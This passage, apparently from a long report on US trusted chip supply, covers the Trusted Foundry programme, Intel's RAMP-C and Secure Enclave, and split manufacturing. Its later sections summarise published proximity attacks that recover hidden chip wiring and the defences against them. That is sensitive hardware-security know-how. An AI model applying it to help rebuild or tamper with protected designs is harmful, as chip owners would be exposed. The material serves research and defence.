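| Late 2026 | 12 nm, going by the 2023 announcement | 2 nm |

The conflict in the 2018 row arises because the National Academies give 90 nm as the most advanced node the programme supported at about that time. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because GAO had told Congress in 2015 that the former IBM plants could make chips below 90 nm, although the other accredited suppliers could not. In 2022 the department also agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $117 million to secure a supply of 45 nm chips from its plant in Malta, New York.

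The accreditation of the Malta plant's 12 nm process in 2023 gave the department the most advanced node available from any accredited supplier, according to DMEA's director, quoted by GlobalFoundries (2023). The process is a refinement of the 14 nm generation, which other companies were already selling in quantity in 2015. The department therefore gained a trusted source of this generation about eight years after commercial customers could buy it.

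In 2022 the United States had none of the world's chip manufacturing capacity below 10 nm, according to the National Academies. Accrediting more American factories would therefore not have closed the gap. The National Academies argued that a foundry that exists mainly to serve the Defense Department cannot stay at the leading edge, so the department would have to give up some of its usual security controls and use a commercial factory. As long as foreign companies led the industry, they said, the department could get trusted chips or the most advanced ones, but no chip that was both.

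Pentagon officials insisted on an American company for the most advanced chips, as Fortune (2024) reported, which left only Intel. TSMC and Samsung were both building factories in the United States, so the department could have tried to work with them. The insistence is a little odd, because the department had relied since 2015 on a supplier owned by Abu Dhabi and had apparently considered a Special Security Agreement sufficient in that case.

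### RAMP-C: paying companies to try Intel's process

Intel had long made the most advanced chips in the United States, but mainly for its own products. In 2021 the Department of Defense chose it for a programme called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C). According to *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024), the programme aimed to show that the department could securely use the most advanced technology without depending on a closed, secure factory.

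The work centred on Intel's 18A process. The name stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nm, and Intel sells the process as a rival to other companies' 2 nm nodes. Intel (2026) divides the programme into three phases:

- In the first, it developed the process, the design tools and the ready-made circuit blocks that outside customers would need to prepare test chips.
- In the second, it brought in early customers and added more blocks and tools. The defence contractors Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in July 2023.
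- In the third, which the department awarded in April 2024, defence companies sent finished layouts to the factory and Intel helped them test the prototypes. Two smaller firms, Trusted Semiconductor Solutions and Reliable MicroSystems, joined at this stage.

Designers normally wait until a process's design kit is finished before starting work, because a change in the drawing rules can force them to start over. RAMP-C paid IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia to start designing for Intel's 18A process before its kit was finished. In return, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others*, Intel learned how these companies rated 18A on speed, power consumption, size and cost.

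So defence money was helping Intel look for commercial customers. This made some sense, because a foundry without them would eventually end up like IBM's.

Intel announced the completion of RAMP-C on 28 July 2026. The programme had produced working design tools and tested prototypes, but Intel named no customer in the announcement that had gone on to order chips in quantity. Nvidia, an early participant, later bought $5 billion of Intel's shares without committing to have Intel make any of its chips.

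### Secure Enclave

Intel expects the defence customers from RAMP-C to move on to Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips for the government in volume. The idea is older than RAMP-C. *‘I don’t know how this happened’* (2024), a Politico investigation, found that in 2018 American intelligence agencies had paid Intel to sketch an earlier version of a secure facility and estimate its cost. The agencies and Intel then repeatedly promoted the project to defence officials. People familiar with the project knew of no plan to hold a competition.

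The defence department had intended to contribute $2.5 billion of a planned $3.5 billion but withdrew in 2024, Shilov reported for Tom's Hardware. The Commerce Department then had to find the money from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Commerce objected to losing almost a tenth of its manufacturing grants this way, according to Federal Times (2024). In September 2024 the government awarded Intel up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, with the defence department managing the programme.

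Public sources do not show whether Secure Enclave relies on DMEA accreditation. Intel describes the programme's purpose as expanding "trusted manufacturing", which sounds like the older scheme, but its July 2026 announcement does not mention DMEA or trusted-supplier status. The programme's supporters had argued that the Trusted Foundry approach was not secure enough for some chips, including the most advanced ones, which suggests they wanted something stricter or at least different. Secure Enclave builds on RAMP-C, which aimed to avoid a closed factory.

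But Secure Enclave is also meant to supply classified chips, according to NAM's *Intel Gets Up to $3 Billion for Defense Chip Production*. Classified designs require cleared people and premises whether or not DMEA accredits the factory. Tom's Hardware describes the programme as a separate manufacturing flow from design through fabrication to packaging.

Intel probably makes these chips in its commercial factories under extra procedures agreed with the government, much like the "overlays" that the 2023 panel proposed. DMEA may have accredited those procedures or may do so later. Accreditation matters to a defence programme that wants to use 18A, because Instruction 5200.44 favours accredited suppliers.

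### Will Intel stay?

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take almost 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion. It paid with subsidies it had already promised the company, including the Secure Enclave money. The government took no seat on the board, but it gained the right to buy another 5% if Intel stopped owning at least 51% of its foundry business. That would make it more costly, though not impossible, for Intel to give up its factories as IBM did. The stake also gives the government a financial interest in a company whose chips its own experts have to judge.

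Intel's foundry business had an operating loss of $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly three times what IBM had expected to lose in a year. Its revenue was $5.8 billion, of which $293 million, about 5%, came from outside customers and most of the rest from Intel's own product divisions. The foundry therefore depends on Intel's sales of its own processors, just as IBM's factories had depended heavily on sales of its computers.

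In July the network-security company Fortinet became the first outside customer that Intel had publicly named under its current chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Fortinet chose an older process, Intel 4. On 18 November Tan said Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) adds that the unnamed company will use a newer version, 18A-P.

*Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Tan put the yield of 18A at 70%. Yield normally means the share of chips on a wafer that work, but Tan did not say how Intel had measured it, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the chip. Microsoft also announced that it would use Intel's packaging technology for some of its chips.

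This is encouraging for the department, which needs orders from other customers to keep the factory modern. But one unnamed customer with an undisclosed order is weak evidence that the business will survive without more public money.

### Access and secrecy

In 2015 GAO criticised the department for planning against malicious changes and leaked secrets but neglecting the risk of depending on one company. The programme's record on secrecy looks better than its record on access. The security arrangements survived a foreign takeover with most of the same people in place, and neither GAO nor the 2023 panel publicly reported a leak from an accredited foundry. The lack of reported leaks is weak evidence, since the government would probably classify any it found. The complaint that the scheme was not secure enough came from advocates of Secure Enclave, a project that Intel had promoted and stood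 to gain from.

How well the programme has secured access depends largely on the type of chip. Weapons stay in service for decades, while commercial foundries move on to new processes and lose interest in old ones. The department also needs some chips that no commercial customer wants. The programme kept such chips available through IBM's departure, GlobalFoundries' retreat from the leading edge and more than twenty years of one-year renewals.

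This was cheap compared with building a domestic foundry. Officials estimated in 2015 that one for the 65 nm to 45 nm range would cost $500 million to $2 billion, or roughly eight to thirty years of spending on trusted services at the rate of the time. Newer nodes are also not always better for military purposes, because they can worsen the performance of analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals such as radio waves.

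The programme succeeded as a way for a tiny customer to keep buying slightly old chips in secret. It did not supply the most advanced chips after its first years, and a contract worth $65 million a year could not have paid for that.

Instruction 5200.44 did more harm than the contracts, because it tied custom military chips to accredited suppliers, and the chips fell behind when the suppliers did. The National Academies give the example of a defence supercomputer for artificial intelligence. Work on it would have had to start in about 2018, when the security rules would have confined its custom chips to the programme's old nodes.

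## How a chip is split between two factories

A customer who cannot get an advanced chip from a trusted factory may still get advanced transistors through split manufacturing. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and lowest metal layers (the FEOL), then ships the unfinished wafers to a simpler, trusted factory, which adds the upper wiring (the BEOL).

### One layout, two files

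The designers of the military radio chip would work much as usual, but with a hybrid process design kit that combines the first factory's rules for the transistors and lower metal with the second factory's rules for the rest. They would then cut the finished layout horizontally and send each factory its own part.

The first factory gets what Knechtel and colleagues call a "sea of largely unconnected gates". Its engineers can recognise each gate and follow the short wires between neighbours, but other connections stop at the top of the last layer they make. The second factory gets a file that shows wires without gates, and could learn little from that file alone. But it also receives the wafers, so it could strip one down and recover the whole circuit. The customer therefore has to trust the second factory.

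Overbuilding also becomes harder, because any surplus wafers the first factory makes are useless unless it works out the missing wiring and adds it.

The second factory can be cheaper because a chip's wires get wider and further apart towards the top. It also has less to do. *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011), a set of slides from the US intelligence agencies' research funder IARPA, gives 15 to 25 masks for the first factory and one to eight for the second.

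### Where to cut

The designers have to choose the last layer that the untrusted factory will make. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri's *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* gives the pitch of each metal layer in a 45 nm process. Pitch is the distance from the centre of one wire to the centre of the next, and the smallest pitch on a layer determines how good the equipment must be.

| Last layer at the untrusted factory | Finest pitch at the trusted factory | Relative to M1 |
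|---|---|---|
| M1 | 140 nm (on M2) | 1.1 times |
| M3 | 280 nm (on M4) | 2.2 times |
| M6 | 800 nm (on M7) | 6.2 times |
| M8 | 1,600 nm (on M9) | 12.3 times |

Cutting after M1, the first metal layer, hides nearly all the wiring between gates from the untrusted factory, but the trusted factory then needs equipment almost as fine as the untrusted one's. Polla concedes in the slides that the first metal layers require a factory as advanced as the transistors do. A customer with such a factory needs a foreign one much less.

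A cut after M8 would suit a very modest factory but would hide only the longest wires and the power supply. Researchers usually cut between M3 and M4, according to *A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues, 2019). Even this hides little of an ordinary layout. Perez and Pagliarini's survey gives figures for two circuits that carry out DES, an old encryption standard. In the smaller circuit, 127 of 1,799 connections (about 7%) reach M4 or higher, and in the larger one, 1,343 of 49,951 (less than 3%) do.

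The two AND gates and the OR gate in the corner of the radio chip would probably sit side by side, and layout software would join them with short wires on M2 or M3. A cut after M3 would leave those wires visible to the untrusted factory. The designers can route chosen wires through the hidden layers instead, but this makes the chip somewhat larger, slower or more power-hungry.

The first factory can instead make a gate array, a uniform grid of transistors whose function is determined entirely by the wiring added later. The grid reveals nothing about the design, and its regularity makes tampering easier to spot. In slides, Polla warns of a "significant design quality compromise", because a circuit built from a standard grid is larger and slower than a custom one.

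### Making the halves fit

In advanced processes, the cut has to come at the top of a metal layer. Factories etch the holes for the vias and the trenches for the wires above them, then fill both with metal in a single step, so the same factory has to make each via and the wire above it. The trusted factory therefore has to start by landing its vias on wires that another company made.

Every factory requires the metal under a via to extend a little beyond it on each side, in case the layers are slightly out of line. The basic test of whether two processes are compatible is

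wire width at the first factory ≥ via width at the second + 2 × margin at the second.

Suppose the trusted factory's smallest via is 100 nm wide and needs a margin of 20 nm on each side. The wire beneath must then be at least 140 nm wide. In the 45 nm process above, M3 has a pitch of 140 nm, so its narrowest wires are perhaps 70 nm wide. Designers would have to widen the metal wherever a via lands, which takes space from other wires. Perez and Pagliarini warn that routing may become impossible when two processes differ too much. Meeting the width requirement is no longer enough in newer processes, because they also have more complicated rules, especially for the ends of wires.

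Ready-made circuit blocks also make a chip harder to split. Standard gates typically use two metal layers and memories four or five, so a low cut goes through them and forces a redesign. The customer may not have the full drawing of a licensed block, because some vendors supply only an outline and leave the foundry to insert the rest. Such a block can't be used in a split chip unless the vendor cooperates.

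The second factory must also line up its masks with patterns that another company's machines put on the wafer. It can align them optically, mechanically or electrically, but the alignment structures enlarge the chip. Rajendran and colleagues add that the thin wafers might crack in transit, or their layers might peel apart. Materials from the two factories may also stick poorly to each other or expand at different rates when heated.

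### Whose fault is a bad wafer?

Nobody can run the radio chip's ordinary tests until the second factory has finished the wafer, because until then most of the chip's gates are not connected to anything outside. The first factory can still measure separate test transistors on the wafer before shipping it.

Split manufacturing makes poor yield hard to explain. If 90% of the chips leave the first factory undamaged and 90% of those survive the second, 81% will work. The customer learns only the 81% figure from the final test. A dead chip might have a faulty transistor, a crack from the journey or a badly placed via, and each factory has a reason to suspect the other. A contract could set measurements that a wafer must pass when it moves between factories, but these would catch only faults that show up in the test structures.

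The same uncertainty could hide sabotage. The first factory might weaken the transistors so that the chips pass every test but fail early in service. To help the customer catch this, Vaidyanathan, Das and Pileggi (2014), in *Detecting reliability attacks during split fabrication using test-only BEOL stack*, propose a set of upper layers made only for testing. These layers would presumably also help settle honest disputes, though the customer would have to pay for wiring that never goes into a product.

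### The IARPA programme

Split manufacturing dates back at least to a 27 May 2004 patent application by Jarvis and colleagues, which Sengupta and colleagues cite. Rajendran and colleagues name the processor company AMD as an early proponent. In about 2006, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities proposed split manufacturing in a white paper to DARPA, the US defence research agency, but IARPA eventually took it up.

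IARPA presented its Trusted Integrated Chips programme to possible bidders in July 2011, and SAM Daily (2011) carried the official notice that October. Offshore foundries would make the transistors, and trusted US facilities would add the metal wiring. The agency wanted the performance of the best commercial foundries and "near 100% assurance" that nobody had tampered with the chips. It planned four years of work in three phases, starting at a conservative node such as 130 nm and moving towards 22 nm. Sandia would coordinate the designs and their fabrication at both factories, so that each research team would not have to negotiate with two foundries.

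The cut was to come after the first or second metal layer, one of the more demanding places to split a chip. IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* lists seven prime contractors, including Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford, Northrop Grumman and a division of Raytheon.

### What the test chips showed

*A Split-Foundry Asynchronous FPGA* (Hill and colleagues, 2013) describes a working split chip. An asynchronous chip has no central clock, and each part signals to the next when its result is ready. It can tolerate wires that are slower than expected, so it was a fairly easy test of split manufacturing. Perez and Pagliarini also describe a split 65 nm asynchronous FPGA test chip by Otero (one of Hill's co-authors) and others, which may well be the same chip.

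*Building trusted ICs using split fabrication* (Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues, 2014) describes 130 nm test chips split after M1, with GlobalFoundries in Singapore as the untrusted foundry and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, as the trusted one. It reports that the chips were negligibly slower and larger than chips made entirely at the untrusted foundry. A companion paper, *Efficient and secure intellectual property (IP) design with split fabrication* (Vaidyanathan, Liu and colleagues, 2014), covers memories and analogue blocks.

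In measurements on ten chips from the companion project, a small split memory ran at the same clock speed as a conventional one while taking up 75% of the area and using 88% of the power. The savings came from a new memory design that the conventional version did not use, so they are not evidence in favour of splitting. The team also built split and conventional versions of a digital-to-analogue converter, and found differences between them no larger than the measurement noise.

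Perez and Pagliarini summarize the Hill and Vaidyanathan demonstrations as having almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5%. The speed results are fairly convincing for these circuits. The fault figure is much weaker, because measuring yield reliably takes a large number of chips. Even if all ten chips in a test work, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence.

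The age of the process is a more serious limitation, since 130 nm was more than a decade old by 2014. By Polla's own reckoning, a factory that can add M2 at that node also has equipment good enough to make the transistors, so IBM could probably have made the entire chip. The experiment showed that two companies' halves can fit together when their processes are closely matched, but it did not test the case the customer cares about, in which the untrusted foundry is several generations ahead.

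GlobalFoundries bought IBM's factories a year later, which put both halves of the experiment under one owner.

### Stacking separate chips

A customer can avoid passing half-made wafers between companies by having each factory finish its own chip and then joining the chips. The chips can be stacked, with vertical metal connections between them, or placed side by side on an interposer, a base that carries the wires between them.

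Kastner, Marangoni-Simonsen and colleagues (2013) proposed a version in which a trusted foundry makes the layer of the stack that holds the critical security functions, and an untrusted foundry makes the other. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2020), in *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention*, instead let untrusted factories make both chips, while a trusted company makes the wiring between them. The secret is then which contact on one chip connects to which contact on the other.

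Stacking eases several of the earlier problems. The two processes no longer have to match wire for wire, and each factory can test its part before the parts are joined, which makes it easier to tell which factory caused a fault. However, connections between chips are much larger than vias inside a chip, so there are fewer of them and each chip keeps most of its own wiring. An untrusted factory may therefore see complete, recognisable blocks, whereas with a split at a low metal layer it would see only individual gates.

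The idea is still current. *TetrisLock* (2025) describes stacks with a control layer from a trusted foundry and a computation layer from an advanced, untrusted one, though the paper itself is about dividing a quantum circuit so that no single compiler receives all of it. Microsoft's decision in November 2026 to use Intel's packaging technology suggests that joining chips is now an ordinary commercial service. This removes one practical obstacle, but a customer would still have to design the product so that the sensitive connections are in the trusted part. US defence programmes have little official guidance on how to do this, since NSA's 2026 report on custom chips mainly covers single chips in their own packages.

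### The government finishing factory

A 2015 study by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, written as IBM prepared to sell its factories, recommended pairing a commercial foundry with a secure government facility that would add the upper wiring. In October 2018 the institute made this its main recommendation, proposing that the government both own and operate the finishing factory.

The 2018 study compared this plan with four others: inviting new bids for the existing contract, building a complete government foundry, buying GlobalFoundries' trusted plants, and using ordinary commercial parts. It judged splitting the most cost-effective because the government would avoid paying for a full factory and could switch to another supplier of transistors if one withdrew, as IBM had.

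By then the Department of Defense had not carried out all the recommendations of 2015, and the institute thought the department's position had become even more precarious. It is unclear from this how much the department had done about splitting in particular. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* reported that the department was building its own factory for mature nodes, where it would add the metal to chips from elsewhere. If the department finished the factory, it has not publicly announced any chips made this way.

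The department put its money into GlobalFoundries and Intel instead. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) mentions no government factory for finishing chips in its chronology of the years since 2018.

### Why it stayed in the laboratory

No company or government is publicly known to have put a split chip of the original kind into production. Classified use is possible, but it would need a commercial foundry to cooperate, and the evidence indicates that foundries have been unwilling.

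The best account of the reasons is NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017). Its working group included defence contractors, chip companies and officials. Someone from Sandia, the laboratory IARPA had chosen to coordinate its split chips, led the part on split fabrication, so the group knew about the research. It saw "No visible near-term likelihood" of a trusted factory finishing wafers from an untrusted one.

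The group mainly argued that every pairing of two factories is in effect a new manufacturing process. Someone has to develop design rules for it, prove that its chips last and build a library of tested circuit blocks. The group cited an estimate that the industry spends about $500 million a year on blocks for TSMC's processes alone. The two companies would also have to license some of their most closely guarded process details to each other.

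This undermines the Potomac Institute's claim that a finishing factory would work with any supplier of transistors. It might, but only after the government had paid for much of this work again with each new supplier. As lower wires became finer, the government would also have to buy better equipment for the finishing factory, or move the cut upwards and hide less of the design from the foundries.

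A large customer might have persuaded two foundries to go to this trouble, but the department's orders were tiny. Perez and Pagliarini suggest that cooperation like the Common Platform, a former alliance of IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries, could have made splitting practical. They doubt the technique will gain ground again, because foundries now compete to offer the best process and rarely work together.

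## Whether the hidden wires stay hidden

Even if two foundries agreed to share a chip, splitting it would protect the design only if the first foundry could not guess the wires it never sees. It can usually guess some of them, because the same software draws both halves of the layout. The software places connected gates close together, since short wires make a chip smaller and faster, and the gates stay there when the designers split the file. Guessing the hidden wires from the positions of the visible parts is called a proximity attack.

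Published attacks have recovered from less than 1% to 100% of the hidden wires. Most of this variation seems to come from which circuit the researchers tested and where they split it.

### Guessing by distance

Suppose the cut has left six gate connections without their wires: three outputs, at positions 1, 5 and 9 along a row, and three inputs, at positions 2, 6 and 8. Engineers call the outputs drivers and the inputs sinks. If each driver feeds a different sink, there are six ways to join them.

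| Driver at 1 feeds | Driver at 5 feeds | Driver at 9 feeds | Total wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 3 units |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7 units |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 9 units |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 13 units |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 15 units |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 15 units |

One arrangement needs less than half as much wire as any other, so an attacker who knows how layout software behaves will pick it.

The shortest wiring is not always the true one, but the visible layers contain other clues. *Security Attack Models for Split Manufacturing of Integrated Circuits* (Chen, 2016) lists seven clues, including distance. A wire that continues into the hidden layers often leaves a stub in the highest visible layer, pointing towards its destination. If the stub at driver 5 runs to the right, that driver probably does not feed the sink at 2, which makes two of the six possible wirings unlikely.

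Loops are another clue, because ordinary logic rarely feeds a gate's output back into its own input. Suppose a visible wire runs from the gate at position 8 to the gate at position 9. Joining the driver at 9 to the sink at 8 would close a loop, so the attacker rejects the 3-unit answer and tries the 7-unit one.

A gate can also drive only a limited electrical load, and the foundry knows the limits from the gate library. The other clues are that signals must arrive within the clock period, that the software tends to line up the vias of connected gates, and that it avoids redundant logic. Chen's program used the redundancy clue to flag about 74% of its own wrong guesses, but it had no good way to correct them and ended up recovering slightly fewer wires.

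The simplest attack takes the loose ends one at a time and joins each to its nearest partner, so an early choice can force a worse one later. Suppose there are drivers at 0 and 3 and sinks at 2 and 4, and each driver is strong enough for only one sink. The driver at 3 is the nearest to both sinks. An attacker who starts by joining it to the sink at 2 must then join 0 to 4, for a total wire length of 5 units. An attacker who chooses both wires together can join 0 to 2 and 3 to 4, for a total of 3.

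Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Cat and Mouse in Split Manufacturing*, choose all the wires together by treating the problem as a network flow. In Chen's version, each driver can send out load up to its limit, each sink must receive the load of its own gate, and sending load along a wire carries a penalty that grows with the wire's length. The program excludes driver-sink pairs that the stubs or the timing rule out, then uses a standard algorithm to find the flow with the lowest total penalty. If the resulting circuit contains a loop, the program deletes the longest guessed wire and solves again.

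### What the attacks recovered

Rajendran and colleagues published the first proximity attack in 2013. They tested it on nine circuits from ISCAS-85, a collection originally meant for comparing chip-testing software, and recovered 96% of the missing connections on average. The circuits ranged from six gates to 3,513. The team divided each circuit into two blocks and hid only the wires between the blocks and those to the circuit's inputs and outputs. This made the attack easy, because there were few loose ends to match and the layout software had arranged the blocks so that matching ends lay close together.

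Many modern layouts are flattened, meaning the software places all the gates together without keeping the blocks apart. On these layouts, Chen found that the simple attack recovered only 8% of the missing connections, while network flow recovered 80%. In another of Chen's experiments, with a lower cut, network flow recovered about 43%.

*Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Li, Patnaik and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest comparison because it tests two attacks on the same layouts, cut at two known layers. The researchers trained a neural network on nine other designs. For each sink, the network receives up to 31 candidate drivers, along with distances, loads, delays, visible wire lengths and images of the surrounding wiring at three scales. It scores the candidates against each other and picks the one with the highest score.

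Network flow recovered 9% of the connections with a cut after M1 and 59% with a cut after M3, while the neural network recovered 11% and 66%. These averages leave out the circuits on which network flow did not finish within 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The neural network had a greater advantage in speed, taking 11 seconds on average at M1, compared with nearly four hours for network flow.

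These circuits are small compared with a commercial processor. In *Are proximity attacks a threat to the security of split manufacturing*, Magaña and colleagues (2016) used designs with millions of connections and found that a common form of the attack seldom got more than 5% right. One design, superblue1, has about 847,000 gates. When they cut it after M2, the best of their four methods recovered 5.5% of the connections.

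Their attack did better at producing a shortlist for each loose end. According to Perez and Pagliarini, one version's shortlist contained the right partner 82% of the time, but the nearest candidate on it was right less than 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues later applied machine learning to the same design. With a cut after M4, their improved program put the right partner on the list in 75% of cases but picked it in only 2.6%. Li and colleagues point out that the lists contained hundreds or even thousands of candidates.

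| Attack | Circuit | Last visible layer | Connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (Rajendran and colleagues) | Nine circuits of 6 to 3,513 gates, in two blocks | Not specified | 96% |
| Network flow (Wang and colleagues) | c7552, 3,513 gates | Not specified | 93% |
| Network flow (Wang and colleagues) | b18, 94,249 gates | Not specified | 17% |
| Network flow, rerun by Li and colleagues | c7552 | M1 / M3 | 12% / 50% |
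| Neural network (Li and colleagues) | c7552 | M1 / M3 | 11% / 72% |
| Neural network (Li and colleagues) | b18 | M1 / M3 | 5% / 24% |
| Distance and routing (Magaña and colleagues) | superblue1, about 847,000 gates | M2 | 5.5% at best |
| Machine learning (Zhang and colleagues) | superblue1 | M4 | 2.6% |

Later attacks still do worse on large designs than on small ones. *Deep Learning Analysis for Split-Manufactured Layouts With Routing Perturbation* (Li, Patnaik and colleagues, 2020) tested a neural network on layouts drawn with a 7 nm gate library. These had four to five times as many loose wire ends as the 45 nm versions, and the attack generally recovered a smaller share of the connections, although it recovered a larger share on b18. UN-SPLIT, a 2023 attack, uses a graph neural network to predict the missing connections.

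As recently as June 2026, *2.5D Root of Trust* called split manufacturing "highly effective" and recommended it for chips that share an interposer. It argues that the factories making the individual chips cannot infer the whole system because they never see the interposer's wiring. Researchers could have made the same argument about ordinary split layouts before 2013. The hidden wires on an interposer join large, recognisable blocks, so some of them may be easier to guess than wires between single gates.

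### Why the results differ

The network-flow attack recovered 93% of the connections in the circuit c7552 when its inventors ran it, but 12% when Li and colleagues ran the released program on a layout cut after M1. Since the circuit and the method were the same, the difference must come mostly from the layout and the cut, and a recovery rate means little unless both are known.

A higher cut leaves fewer loose ends, which makes each one easier to match. Cutting superblue1 after M8 leaves 1.2% as many loose ends as cutting it after M2. The attacker also sees more of the circuit, and the recovery rate does not count the wires that were never hidden. A rate of 60% after a high cut can mean that the attacker has almost the entire circuit, while the same rate after M1 would leave many thousands of errors in a large design.

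Larger designs are also harder to reconnect, because each loose end has more possible partners. A low success rate can still mean a serious leak. When Li and colleagues cut b18 after M3, there were 9,359 possible drivers, so a blind guess would be right about 0.01% of the time. The neural network was right 24% of the time, more than two thousand times as often. The layout therefore contained a lot of information about the hidden connections, though not enough to rebuild the circuit.

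### Most of the wires are not most of the function

Rajendran and colleagues warned against judging a defence by the number of wires an attacker gets right. In one test on the circuit C3540, the attacker correctly joined 85% of the connections, but half of the rebuilt circuit's output bits were wrong. One wrong wire near the start of a calculation can corrupt every later result that depends on it.

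An attacker can also get many of the wires wrong but few of the outputs. The two circuits considered earlier for a corner of the radio chip, (*a* AND *b*) OR (*c* AND *d*) and ((*a* AND *b*) OR *c*) AND *d*, use the same three gates. Each has seven connections, counting the final output, and three of the seven differ. But the circuits give different answers for only two of the sixteen possible inputs, when *a* and *b* are 1 and *d* is 0. An attacker who chose the wrong circuit would have 43% of the wires wrong and 12.5% of the outputs wrong.

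Researchers therefore also report the Hamming distance, the share of output bits that differ between the true circuit and the attacker's version over many test inputs. The defender wants 50%, because at 100% the attacker would only have to invert every output. *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2018) adds a third measure, the output error rate. This is normally the share of inputs for which at least one output bit is wrong, so it can be high even when most bits are right.

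How many hidden wires an attacker must recover depends on his goal. Someone who plans to overbuild the chip must get every important wire right. If he guessed 100 wires, each with an independent 96% chance of being right, he would get them all right in fewer than one attempt in fifty. He also could not tell which guesses were wrong unless he had a working chip. With such a chip, an attack based on the satisfiability solvers used against logic locking recovered a logically correct version of every circuit tested, including b18. Someone who wants to insert a Trojan may need only the few wires around his target, and a 24% chance of guessing each one could make the attempt worthwhile.

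Memories are easier to rebuild because their layout is regular. Vaidyanathan, Liu and colleagues, who made the 130 nm split memory, showed that an attacker can identify the repeated cells with pattern-matching software and work out the missing wires from how memories are normally built. In response, they made the circuits around the storage cells less regular and built them from ordinary logic gates.

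### Making distance misleading

The most direct defence is to make sure the nearest partner is not the right one. Rajendran and colleagues swapped the positions of connections on the edges of their blocks, choosing the swaps that would corrupt the most output bits if they misled an attacker. In the largest circuit, 49 swaps were enough to bring the Hamming distance to 50%. The attacker still recovered 87% of the connections on average, but the rebuilt circuits got 42% of their output bits wrong, up from about 10% before the swaps. The team did not measure how much the swaps slowed the circuits or raised their power use.

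Moving whole gates is less reliable. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of doing it on b18, where their own attack had recovered 15% of the connections. The attack then recovered 14%, 16% and 17%, so two of the three defences made it slightly more successful. The layouts needed 0.6% to 8% more wire. Moving the gates slightly apparently leaves most of the pattern intact, and the software then routes the wires as neatly as before.

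Sengupta and colleagues, in their 2017 paper, asked how much the distances give away in total. For each pair of gates in a layout, let *X* be the horizontal distance between them plus the vertical distance, and let *D* record whether a wire joins them. The leakage is the mutual information between the two,

I(*X*; *D*) = H(*X*) − H(*X* | *D*).

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(*X*) is the uncertainty about the distance between two gates, and H(*X* | *D*) is the uncertainty that remains after learning whether they are connected. The difference between the two is symmetrical, so it also measures how much the distance reveals about whether the gates are connected.

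Suppose half the pairs in a sample are connected, and each pair is either near or far. If 80% of the connected pairs are near and 80% of the unconnected pairs are far, H(*X*) is 1 bit and H(*X* | *D*) is about 0.72 bits, so the layout leaks about 0.28 bits per pair. If half of each group is near, the layout leaks nothing. Nearly all pairs in a real chip are unconnected, which makes the leakage per pair much smaller, so the measure is most useful for comparing different layouts of the same circuit.

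Placing the gates at random brings the leakage close to zero, but Perez and Pagliarini describe the overhead as excessive. Sengupta and colleagues' method has less overhead. It colours the gates so that no two connected gates share a colour, then places each colour in its own area, so immediate neighbours are usually unconnected. With a cut after M1, this reduced an attacker's success on c7552 from 13% to 2%, with a penalty of less than 10% in power, speed and area.

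Mutual information is a better measure than the success of any one attack, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. But it covers only distance. A layout that scores zero can still reveal hidden connections through the direction of the stubs or the load limits, and an attacker who knows about the colouring learns that gates in the same area are not connected to each other.

### Lifting wires and drawing false ones

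Designers can also hide more wires by routing them through the upper layers, which researchers call wire lifting. One way is to mark parts of the lower layers as blocked, so that the routing software has to go around or above them. Magaña and colleagues proposed a way to do this without enlarging the chip. In a later paper, Li and colleagues placed the blocks at random so that a neural network could not learn a fixed pattern.

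They tested this on six circuits cut after M6, against an attacker who had trained on other protected designs. The attacker's success rate fell from about 61% to 35% with the lighter version, and to 27% with the heavier one, which uses more blocks. The lighter version increased total wire length by 11% to 19% and power by 2% to 4%. The heavier version increased wire length by 16% to 28% and power by 3% to 10%. This is a real improvement for a moderate increase in wire length and power, though an attacker who gets a quarter of the hidden wires right still knows a lot about the chip.

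A more selective method, which Perez and Pagliarini call concerted wire lifting, hides wires that feed many gates and adds dummy connections beside short ones. It reduced the attacker's success on c7552 from 98% to zero, averaged over cuts after M3, M4 and M5. The chip became 17% larger and used 9% more power. Yet even with none of the hidden wires right, only about 26% of the output bits in the attacker's version were wrong.

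Patnaik and colleagues' *Raise Your Game* goes further by giving the layout software a false circuit. They swap randomly chosen connections in the netlist and let the software place and route the result as if it were genuine. They then restore the true connections in the BEOL, using cells that work like small switch boxes. The distances, stubs and loads that the first foundry sees therefore fit the wrong circuit. On both the smallest and the largest circuits that Perez and Pagliarini list, the attacker's success fell from over 90% to zero, with overall overhead below 10%.

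A score of zero is a little suspicious, because a blind guess would occasionally be right. The attacks in these tests relied on the layout, which was designed to be misleading. An attacker who knew about the method might look for the correction cells or treat the most obvious partner as the least likely one. The result shows that the defence beats existing attacks, but the layout may still contain useful information.

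| Defence | Circuits | Recovered before | Recovered after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping block connections | Nine ISCAS-85 circuits | 96% | 87% | Not measured |
| Moving gates | b18 | 15% | 14–17% | 0.6–8% more wire |
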